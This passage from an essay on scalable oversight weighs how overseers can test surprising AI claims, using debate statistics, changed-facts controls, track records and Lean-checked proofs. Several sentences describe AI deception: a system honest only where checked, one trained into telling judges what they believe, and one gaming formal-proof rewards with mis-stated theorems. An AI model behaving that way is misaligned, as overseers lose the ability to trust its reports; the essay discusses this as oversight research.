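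It also misses 70 of the 100 surprising truths. If she built the system to learn things people wouldn't have worked out for themselves, she has lost most of what she wanted.

Of the 75 surprising answers the test supports, 30 (40%) are true. She shouldn't believe such an answer yet, but it is four times as likely to be true as a surprising answer picked at random, so the test is useful for deciding what to investigate. If she sends all 75 to experts who can settle them reliably, she will find 30 surprising truths. Finding that many by picking questions at random would take about 300 investigations. With the experts' corrections, she would be right about 930 of the 1,000 questions, more than with intuition alone.

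The test is much less informative when a surprising answer loses than when one wins. Of the 925 surprising answers that lose, 70 (7.6%) are true, compared with 10% of all surprising answers before the test. So "rejects" in the argument's conclusion can only mean "does not support".

### Adding an undecided verdict

A tester can build this distinction into the test by allowing a third verdict, "undecided", when neither side wins clearly. Suppose she does this with the same 1,000 questions, and most of the mistakes were in close contests.

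| | Supports the intuitive answer | Undecided | Supports the surprising answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive answer is true | 800 | 95 | 5 |
| Surprising answer is true | 20 | 60 | 20 |

The test now supports only 25 surprising answers, but 20 of them (80%) are true. It supports the wrong answer on 20 of the questions where the surprising answer is true, down from 70. If the overseer falls back on intuition whenever the verdict is undecided, she will be right 915 times. The undecided questions are worth investigating, because the surprising answer is true for 60 of the 155 (39%).

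If the test can return "undecided" as a third verdict, a tie between the two sides leaves the counterintuitive truth open instead of rejecting it. But when the intuitive error wins clearly, the test still supports a falsehood unless the tester also demands more than a win. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman demands a fully satisfactory reason, though this standard excludes many true answers, including some intuitive ones.

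Real judges may be harder to sort than the invented ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people were right 61% of the time after debates. They were right 75% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100, but only 28% of judgments met that threshold. A tester who treated the rest as undecided would have had no verdict for 72% of the judgments, and a quarter of the remaining verdicts would still have been wrong.

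### The cost of each error

Whether to act on a surprising answer depends on what the overseer stands to gain or lose, as well as on how likely it is to be true. Let G be the gain from acting on it if it is true, and L the loss from acting on it if it is false, both compared with doing nothing. Acting is worthwhile on average if the chance that the answer is true exceeds

L / (G + L)

The patient whose AI system tells her that her drug does nothing for people like her could stop taking it for a month, under her doctor's supervision, and start again if her symptoms returned. If G is 10 and L is 2, she needs only a 17% chance that the AI is right, so 40% is enough. She would also learn whether her symptoms return without the drug.

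Now suppose the system recommends releasing a foreign insect to control a crop pest. Nobody can recall the insects if they turn out to also eat the crop. If G is 10 and L is 200, the required chance is 95%, so even the 80% from the test with an undecided verdict is too low. Ignoring a true insight does less harm here, because farmers can release the insects next year if better evidence turns up.

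Ignoring a true insight can also do irreversible harm, for example if it is a warning that a dam will burst on Thursday. If a needless evacuation does 1 unit of harm and a timely one does 99 units of good, evacuating is worthwhile when the chance of a burst is above 1%. A warning that lost the test but still had a 7.6% chance of being true would be worth acting on. Barnes and Christiano wanted debate to show supervisors when an AI system has information that a plan it recommends will have terrible consequences. But the 7.6% figure assumes that one in ten surprising answers is true. If a system invented many warnings to frighten people, the chance that any one of them was true would be far lower.

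The two errors also have different effects when developers use the verdicts to train an AI system. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* says that rewarding a wrong answer teaches the system that bad reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. In three of its five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, adding a critic reduced how often judges approved wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed how often they rejected right ones. But those judges assessed one answer at a time. When judges have to choose between two answers, rejecting the true one means rewarding the false one, and a system trained that way may learn to tell its judges what they already think.

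### Alexander's case for ignoring arguments

Scott Alexander defends the habit of ignoring arguments one can't assess in his essay about Velikovsky, published in January 2013 and later reposted on Slate Star Codex. A friend had complained that people lack the basic skill of believing arguments, meaning that they hear a valid case and don't accept its conclusion. Alexander agreed at first, then decided that people with this skill would be in terrible danger, because politicians, dishonest businessmen and smooth-talking partners could argue them into anything. He thinks refusing to believe anything that sounds weird is a sensible defence for most people.

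He trusts his own reasoning on most subjects and doesn't recommend ignoring all arguments. He makes an exception for fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. He also praises doctors who ignore exciting new studies until others have checked them.

This is good advice for the patient, but it depends on false arguments being as convincing as true ones. In the invented test, a true surprising answer wins six times as often as a false one (30% against 5%), so ignoring the result would waste information. The habit also protects whatever people already believe. Alexander notes that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work.

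The best reply builds on Alexander's concession that he is glad some people never acquire the habit, because only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. Most people can leave that work to specialists, as Alexander leaves ancient history to the professors. But if an AI system knows more than all the specialists, its overseers must do the work themselves. They can follow his advice not to do anything drastic because of an argument they can't assess. But they shouldn't follow him in refusing to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the argument is right, because then they would have no reason to investigate it.

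### Continental drift

Specialists can be wrong for decades. Early in the twentieth century, the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since drifted apart. Oreskes's *Continental Drift* describes how geologists rejected the idea in the 1920s and accepted it only forty years later.

Wegener could point to matching fossils and rocks on distant continents, and to signs of ancient climates that didn't fit the continents' present positions. Oreskes rejects the usual explanation for his defeat, which is that nobody knew what could move a continent. The British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed that slow currents in the rock below the crust carried the continents, which is close to what scientists believe today. She blames earlier commitments, especially among Americans. Continental drift conflicted with a model of the Earth's crust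 that had worked very well for them, and with their habit of using the present to interpret the past. In 1933 two geologists suggested that animals had crossed between the continents on strips of land that later sank. They had no evidence for these land bridges except the fossils they were trying to explain, but the idea became popular.

The physicist James Trefil thinks scientists in the 1930s and 1940s were right to reject drift on the evidence they had. For instance, measurements that seemed to show Greenland moving had errors larger than the movement itself. According to Works in Progress' *On the origin of continents*, Wegener's figure for Greenland's speed was about a hundred times too high, and he thought continents pushed through the ocean floor like icebreakers. Oreskes and Trefil disagree about how good the early evidence was, but on either account it would have been defensible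 to call drift "undecided" but not "shown false".

New measurements did much more than further argument to settle whether continents move. In 1937 the South African geologist Alexander du Toit published a thorough survey of the evidence for continental drift, but it had little effect in North America. In the 1950s British geophysicists studying magnetism in rocks found signs that the continents had moved. Other researchers then predicted that if new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, the sea floor should have parallel stripes of rock magnetised in opposite directions. A geologist could check for the stripes without first finding it plausible that continents move, and by 1966 scientists had confirmed that they exist. Trefil writes that, once such data began to arrive, the scientific community changed its mind in less than five years.

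People remember Wegener because he turned out to be right, so his story is weak evidence that surprising ideas deserve more belief than experts give them. Suppose experts reject 1,000 surprising ideas, of which 10 are true, and historians write about all 10 of those and only 10 of the false ones. Half of the rejected ideas that people remember will be true, although only 1% of all the rejected ideas are. The title of Inside Science's *Scientific Consensus Is Almost Never Wrong — Almost* (2015) presents errors like the rejection of continental drift as rare. A tester who wants to know how many truths her test rejects would have to follow up a random sample of the rejected answers, including the many that look too silly to check, instead of relying on famous cases.

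## How to tell a counterintuitive truth from an unsupported claim

To check the answers her test rejected, a tester needs methods that don't depend on more persuasion. She can change the facts and see whether the argument still works, look at outcomes, have a computer check a proof, or see whether people who learned an insight can do anything new with it.

### Changing the fact that matters

A sound argument for a surprising answer depends on the facts that make the answer true. If the tester changes one of those facts so that the answer becomes false, the argument must now contain a false statement or a step that doesn't follow. Judges who understood it should stop accepting its conclusion. The argument about Linda passed this test, called the changed-facts control, when Trouche and colleagues reused it on a puzzle it didn't fit.

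Suppose the AI system tells the patient that her drug does nothing for her because she has a gene variant that stops her liver from turning the drug into its active form. A tester could give the same argument to two other groups, asking one to imagine that they have the variant and the other that they don't. If the argument persuades 60% of the first group and 10% of the second, its persuasiveness depends on the right fact, namely whether the patient has the variant. If the system had instead argued that drug companies exaggerate and that many people take useless pills for years, it would probably have persuaded both groups equally well, because nothing in that argument depends on anyone's genes. The patient should ignore that second argument, though the drug may still be useless for her.

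A sound argument can fail the control if the judges don't see which fact matters. Let k be the share of judges who notice the fact. Suppose the argument persuades 80% of them when the fact supports the conclusion and none of them when it doesn't. It persuades 60% of the other judges either way. The ratio between the two success rates is

(0.8 × k + 0.6 × (1 − k)) / (0.6 × (1 − k))

The ratio is 13 if 90% of judges notice the fact, but about 1.3 if only 20% do. At the lower ratio, the tester could easily mistake a sound argument for an empty one.

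She can tell them apart by repeating both versions with an opponent who points to the fact. If the judges now reject the argument only where the fact has changed, the argument was sound and the judges hadn't been paying attention. If they still treat the two versions alike, either the argument doesn't depend on the fact or the judges can't understand how it does, and experts might be able to tell which.

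The control shows whether a conclusion depends on a fact, but not whether the fact is true. If the AI system invented the research on the gene variant, its argument would still pass. The tester also has to know which fact to change. She can ask the advocate what would make the claim false, but a dishonest advocate could name a convenient fact, so the opponent should be able to choose one too. The control works best for arguments that depend on one or two facts, while the long arguments that prover-estimator debate breaks into parts may depend on hundreds.

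### Outcomes that need no argument

A judge can check whether a prediction comes true without understanding the claim it is based on. The prediction is useful only if the two sides expect different outcomes, so both advocates should write down their probabilities beforehand.

Suppose the patient thinks there is a 40% chance that the system is right about her drug, and she agrees with her doctor to stop taking it for a month. The system's advocate says her symptoms have a 20% chance of returning, since anyone can have a bad month. The opponent, who says the drug works, puts the chance at 80%. If the symptoms stay away, the odds that the system is right are multiplied by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and her estimate rises from 40% to about 73%. If they return, it falls to about 14%. If both advocates had said 50%, she would have learned nothing from the month. Writing the figures down beforehand also keeps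 the losing side from claiming afterwards that it expected the result.

A simulation gives results much faster than a month without a drug, but it shows only what follows from its rules. The two versions of Monty Hall's host show why both sides should agree on those rules before anyone runs it.

People who bet on a claim lose their stake if they're wrong, which discourages them from defending claims they don't believe. But until the result is known, a bet shows only that someone is confident, and many cranks are confident too. An AI system's bet doesn't show even that unless its developers have trained it to pursue something that depends on the result.

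A track record consists of many settled predictions, and it should include only questions on which the system disagreed with the obvious answer. In the invented test with 1,000 questions, someone who always gave the intuitive answer would have been right 90% of the time without any insight. The record also needs to be long if the stakes are high. Before releasing the foreign insect, the overseer wanted to be 95% sure. A system that is right 95% of the time would answer 59 questions in a row correctly about 5% of the time, so she would need an unbroken run of about that length to rule out a lower success rate at the usual confidence level.

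### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

The questions that people manage to settle may differ from those that remain open. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website listing about 1,000 problems posed by Paul Erdős. The Decoder quotes him complaining that some mathematicians saw AI systems solve a few simple ones and wrongly concluded that all Erdős's problems were amusing novelties. The problems solved first were easier than many of those left, such as the unit distance problem. An AI system's record may likewise be a poor guide to its answers on harder questions if it comes mostly from questions that were easy to settle.

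Training is another reason for doubt, because developers can reward an AI system for being right only on questions with known answers. On other questions, they can reward it only for giving answers that people approve of, which may teach it to be convincing. A deceptive system could also answer honestly wherever it expects someone to check, as one of the liars in deception chess gave mostly good advice while waiting for a chance to betray the player.

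Let r be the system's success rate on surprising claims that people could check, b the share of surprising claims that are true in general, and c the chance that its record carries over to claims nobody can check. If the record doesn't carry over, the system's word is worth nothing there, so the chance that an uncheckable claim is true is

c × r + (1 − c) × b

With r at 90%, b at 10% and c at 50%, this is 50%. Even a perfect record (r at 100%) would raise it only to 55%. More successes on checkable questions hardly help, because the doubt is whether they are relevant.

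Evidence about c would help. The tester could pick a random sample of the supposedly uncheckable claims and settle them, however much work that takes. She could also mix in questions that look uncheckable to the system but whose answers she knows. Forecasts that can be checked in a few years are also useful, since nobody can know the outcomes when the system makes them. None of these methods covers a claim that is truly uncheckable, but if a system does well on them, the tester has better grounds for trusting it on the rest.

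### Mathematics that a judge can check

In mathematics, some surprising claims can be settled by arithmetic. The Jacobian conjecture says that a polynomial function can be reversed if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much it stretches or shrinks space around each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces the post with the counterexample that Alpöge found with Fable. With u standing for 1 + xy, it turns the point (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

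- u³z + y²u(3u + 1)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(3u + 1)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone can check by hand that the function sends both (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) to (0, 2, 0), so it can't be reversed. Monash Lens gives its determinant as −2 everywhere, and confirming that takes longer but is routine algebra. The counterexample disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions and leaves the two-dimensional case open.

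### Computer-checked proof

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture was much harder to check. It is about polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. If you walk from corner to corner along the edges, the diameter is the number of edges you need for the two corners that are farthest apart. Warren Hirsch originally conjectured that a polytope with n sides in d dimensions never has a diameter greater than n − d. A cube, for example, has 6 sides in 3 dimensions and a diameter of 3. Francisco Santos disproved the conjecture in 2010 with a polytope whose diameter was about 5% above n − d. The weaker polynomial version is that the diameter never exceeds some fixed polynomial in n and d, however large that polynomial is.

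Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls that he ran an online collaboration in 2010 to prove or disprove the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. It stayed open until 24 November 2026, when OpenAI released an AI disproof. The disproof wasn't counterintuitive to experts, because they had no shared intuition about the conjecture. According to Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, some researchers expected it to be true and others false, but most wouldn't have bet either way. No one could settle the question by looking at an example, either. An AI model told Huiberts that the smallest polytope in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions, a number with ten quintillion digits.

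Huiberts believed the result without reading the proof because it had passed Lean. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as a proof assistant, introduced in 2013, that spares mathematicians much repeated checking by hand. Someone rewrites a proof as computer code, and Lean checks whether each step follows from the ones before. Neither good writing nor the judge's intuition affects the result. The obfuscated arguments that defeated human debaters would also fail, because one false claim among 1,024 would stop a proof from compiling.

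OpenAI's release in October shows that errors can get through without this check. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. None of the three came with Lean code. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair a proof. The mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors. OpenAI had warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues," as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release.

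The theorems in the three withdrawn papers should be considered undecided, not false. A wrong proof leaves a theorem as uncertain as it was before anyone wrote the proof.

### Whether the computer checked the right claim

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to confirm that the statement means what they think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean for all natural numbers and forget that Lean counts 0 as one of them. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement.

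That mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the false statement. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. Suppose someone formalising the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture accidentally allowed any network of points to count as the corners and edges of a polytope. A long enough chain of points would then exceed any bound, and Lean would correctly accept a proof of a trivial statement. An AI system that earns rewards for proofs that compile might learn to make such mistakes.

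According to Xena, 290 theorems in OpenAI's release came with formal proofs in Lean, but the code for about 38 of them (13%) doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. Johan Commelin, who directs a project that maintains Lean's mathematical library, told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that comparing the paper's statement with the code's can't be automated and needs human experts.

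This is usually far less work than checking the proof, but it can still be a lot. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Understanding the statement alone takes about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and thought the best evidence that the statement is right was that Axiom's system had proved it. That is reasonable, since a classification with a wrong definition in it would probably be false.

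Running the check can also be difficult. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the 13 million lines of code were too much for his computer to handle. He declined to vouch for the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Lean has also had a bug of a kind that can make it accept a false proof. Even so, a tester who trusts Lean and has checked the statement takes much less on trust than one who relies on an eloquent advocate.

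Papers without formal proofs can be hard even for experts to judge. Mihalis Dafermos, who studies the mathematics of black holes, told Quanta Magazine that he couldn't point to a specific flaw in several of OpenAI's papers in his field. The papers were too vague to count as proofs. In a both-sides persuasion test, an opponent who can't name a flaw is at a disadvantage, but a tester who asks for a checkable proof doesn't need to name one.

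Few claims outside mathematics can be proved like this. Lean can verify a proof that the cab in the taxicab problem has a 41% chance of being Blue, given the usual assumptions, but it can't determine whether Blue cabs have more accidents than Green ones. Many theorems don't have formal proofs yet, so lacking one is hardly evidence against a claim.

### Teaching the insight

Someone who has understood an idea, and not just accepted it, can usually solve new problems with it. The study in which Schut and colleagues taught AlphaZero's ideas to chess grandmasters is the best example with superhuman knowledge. It had three phases:

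1. Each grandmaster chose a move in 12 or 16 positions, four for each of three or four ideas.
2. They saw the same positions again with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated.
3. They chose moves in new positions that involved the same ideas.

A move counted as correct if AlphaZero would have played it.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
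| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages imply that the four players got 13 of 52 positions right before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. Five of the 11 extra correct answers came from the first player, who had got none right before the lesson.

In one position, the natural move was to develop a bishop to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked the opponent into a pawn move that weakened the king's defences, and then brought it back. The grandmaster had chosen the natural move, but called AlphaZero's "clever" after seeing it. This player found AlphaZero's move in none of the four positions for this idea before the lesson, and in two of the four new positions afterwards. The lesson on another idea, giving up material for space, seems to have failed. The player found AlphaZero's move in a position before the lesson, then rejected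 it in a later one because of a reply that AlphaZero didn't rate as dangerous.

Schut and colleagues used a control group only for the AI students. They trained one copy of an early version of AlphaZero on examples of an idea and another on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The first copy learned the idea faster. No grandmasters studied random positions, so some of the grandmasters' improvement may have come from practice, from easier positions in the last phase, or from learning that AlphaZero often plays moves that look unnatural. The ideas were also a small selection. The test with AI students removed 97.6% of the candidates, and a test for novelty removed 27% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in 100.

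Scoring players by how often they agree with the teacher is generally risky. An astrologer can teach students to read new birth charts as she would, but their agreement with her would show only that they had learned her method, not that it works. This matters less in chess, because AlphaZero plays at a superhuman level. When the teacher's skill is in doubt, the tester should score students by results.

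For chess, she could divide players at random into three groups. One would study examples of the real idea, another would study random AlphaZero positions, and the third would learn an attractive but false principle from an equally good teacher. All three would then play out new positions against a strong program. If the real idea were sound, the first group should score best. Players taught an unsupported claim would gain confidence and a vocabulary, but would score no better than those who studied random positions.

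Some insights can't pass this test. For example, a warning that a dam will burst on Thursday doesn't come with new problems to solve. People may also be unable to learn some kinds of knowledge, and in that case a failed lesson shows only that the teaching failed. The proof about Linda is short, yet many students who had accepted it got a follow-up puzzle wrong.

### Combining the checks

A tester can put these checks together into one procedure with three possible verdicts:

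1. State the claim exactly, with its assumptions, and have both advocates name results that would count against their side.
2. Run a both-sides persuasion test to help decide how much effort the claim deserves.
3. Run a changed-facts control on the better argument. If the argument fails, discard it but keep the claim.
4. Look for a check that doesn't depend on whether the judge finds the claim plausible, such as a calculation, a formal proof, an experiment or a prediction. Write down how likely each side thinks each result is.
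5. Carry out the check. Call the claim "supported" if it passes a check that false claims would rarely pass, and "rejected" if it fails one that true claims would rarely fail.
6. Otherwise, call it "undecided", give it a probability, and note what would change the verdict.

The outcome of an argument is never enough by itself to mark a claim "supported" or "rejected". When the tester estimates the probability in the last step, she shouldn't multiply the ratios from several checks as if they were independent. For example, the persuasion test and the changed-facts control use similar judges, so the same mistakes may affect both.

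In the Monty Hall problem, switching wins two times in three if the host always reveals a goat and picks at random when he has two goats to choose from. This claim could well lose the persuasion test. If 19% of judges favour switching at the start, like the students Mueser and Granberg studied, more than 38% of the others would have to change their minds for switching to win a majority. The changed-facts control might also fail, because judges may not notice when the host starts opening doors at random.

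But both advocates can read the rule and agree on a program that follows it. Suppose they simulate 300 games and switching wins 200, as the claim predicts. That result is about 24 million times more likely if switching wins with probability 2/3 than if it wins with probability 1/2, so even a judge who had been 99% sure of 1/2 should change her mind. A short formal proof that included the host's rule would also settle the matter. The verdict is "supported", and the claim that switching makes no difference is "rejected".

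An eloquent advocate says that anyone can make money at roulette by betting one unit on red and doubling the stake after every loss. The advocate argues that red has to come up eventually, and that the win will cover all the earlier losses plus one unit. The bettor then starts again with one unit.

This argument fails the changed-facts control. On a wheel where red came up only once in ten spins, a player with 1,023 units would lose everything in about a third of her rounds, but every word of the argument would still be true because it includes neither the odds nor how much money she has.

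Looking at outcomes could mislead the tester here. A European wheel has 37 pockets, 18 of them red, and 1,023 units are enough for ten bets in a row. The chance of losing all ten is (19/37)^10, or about 1 in 784. If she simulated 100 rounds, there would be an 88% chance that the player won every one of them. An exact calculation is safer:

0.9987 × 1 − 0.0013 × 1,023 ≈ −0.3

The player loses about 0.3 units per round on average, so the verdict is "rejected". The advocate could reply with a valid formal proof that a player with unlimited money and time always comes out ahead. Lean would accept it, but a reader who compared its assumptions with the original claim would see that the proof is about a different player.

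An AI system forecasts that if a country abolishes patents on medicines, its companies and universities will develop more new drugs over the next 30 years than they would have with patents. Most judges think the opposite, because drug companies recover the cost of research through patents.

Suppose the forecast wins its persuasion test and passes the changed-facts control, because judges stop believing it when they hear that the government won't pay for the lost research. That shows the argument depends on the government paying, but not that the government would pay. A formal proof could show that the conclusion follows from an economic model, but the model might not fit the country. Even waiting 30 years wouldn't settle the question, because nobody could observe how many drugs the same country would have developed with patents.

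The tester could still learn something from a small trial that suspended patents on new antibiotics. Suppose one in ten surprising forecasts of this sort is true, and winning the persuasion test triples the odds, raising the chance to 25%. The system's advocate then gives a 60% chance that companies and universities will start more antibiotic studies within three years, and the opponent gives 40%. If more studies do start, the odds rise by half, and the chance becomes about 33%.

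The verdict is "undecided". Abolishing all drug patents on a one-in-three chance would be rash if companies that closed their laboratories were unlikely to reopen them, but the government could extend the trial to a few more kinds of drug. The system's record on other policy forecasts could raise or lower that estimate, particularly if some of those forecasts had looked just as hard to check.
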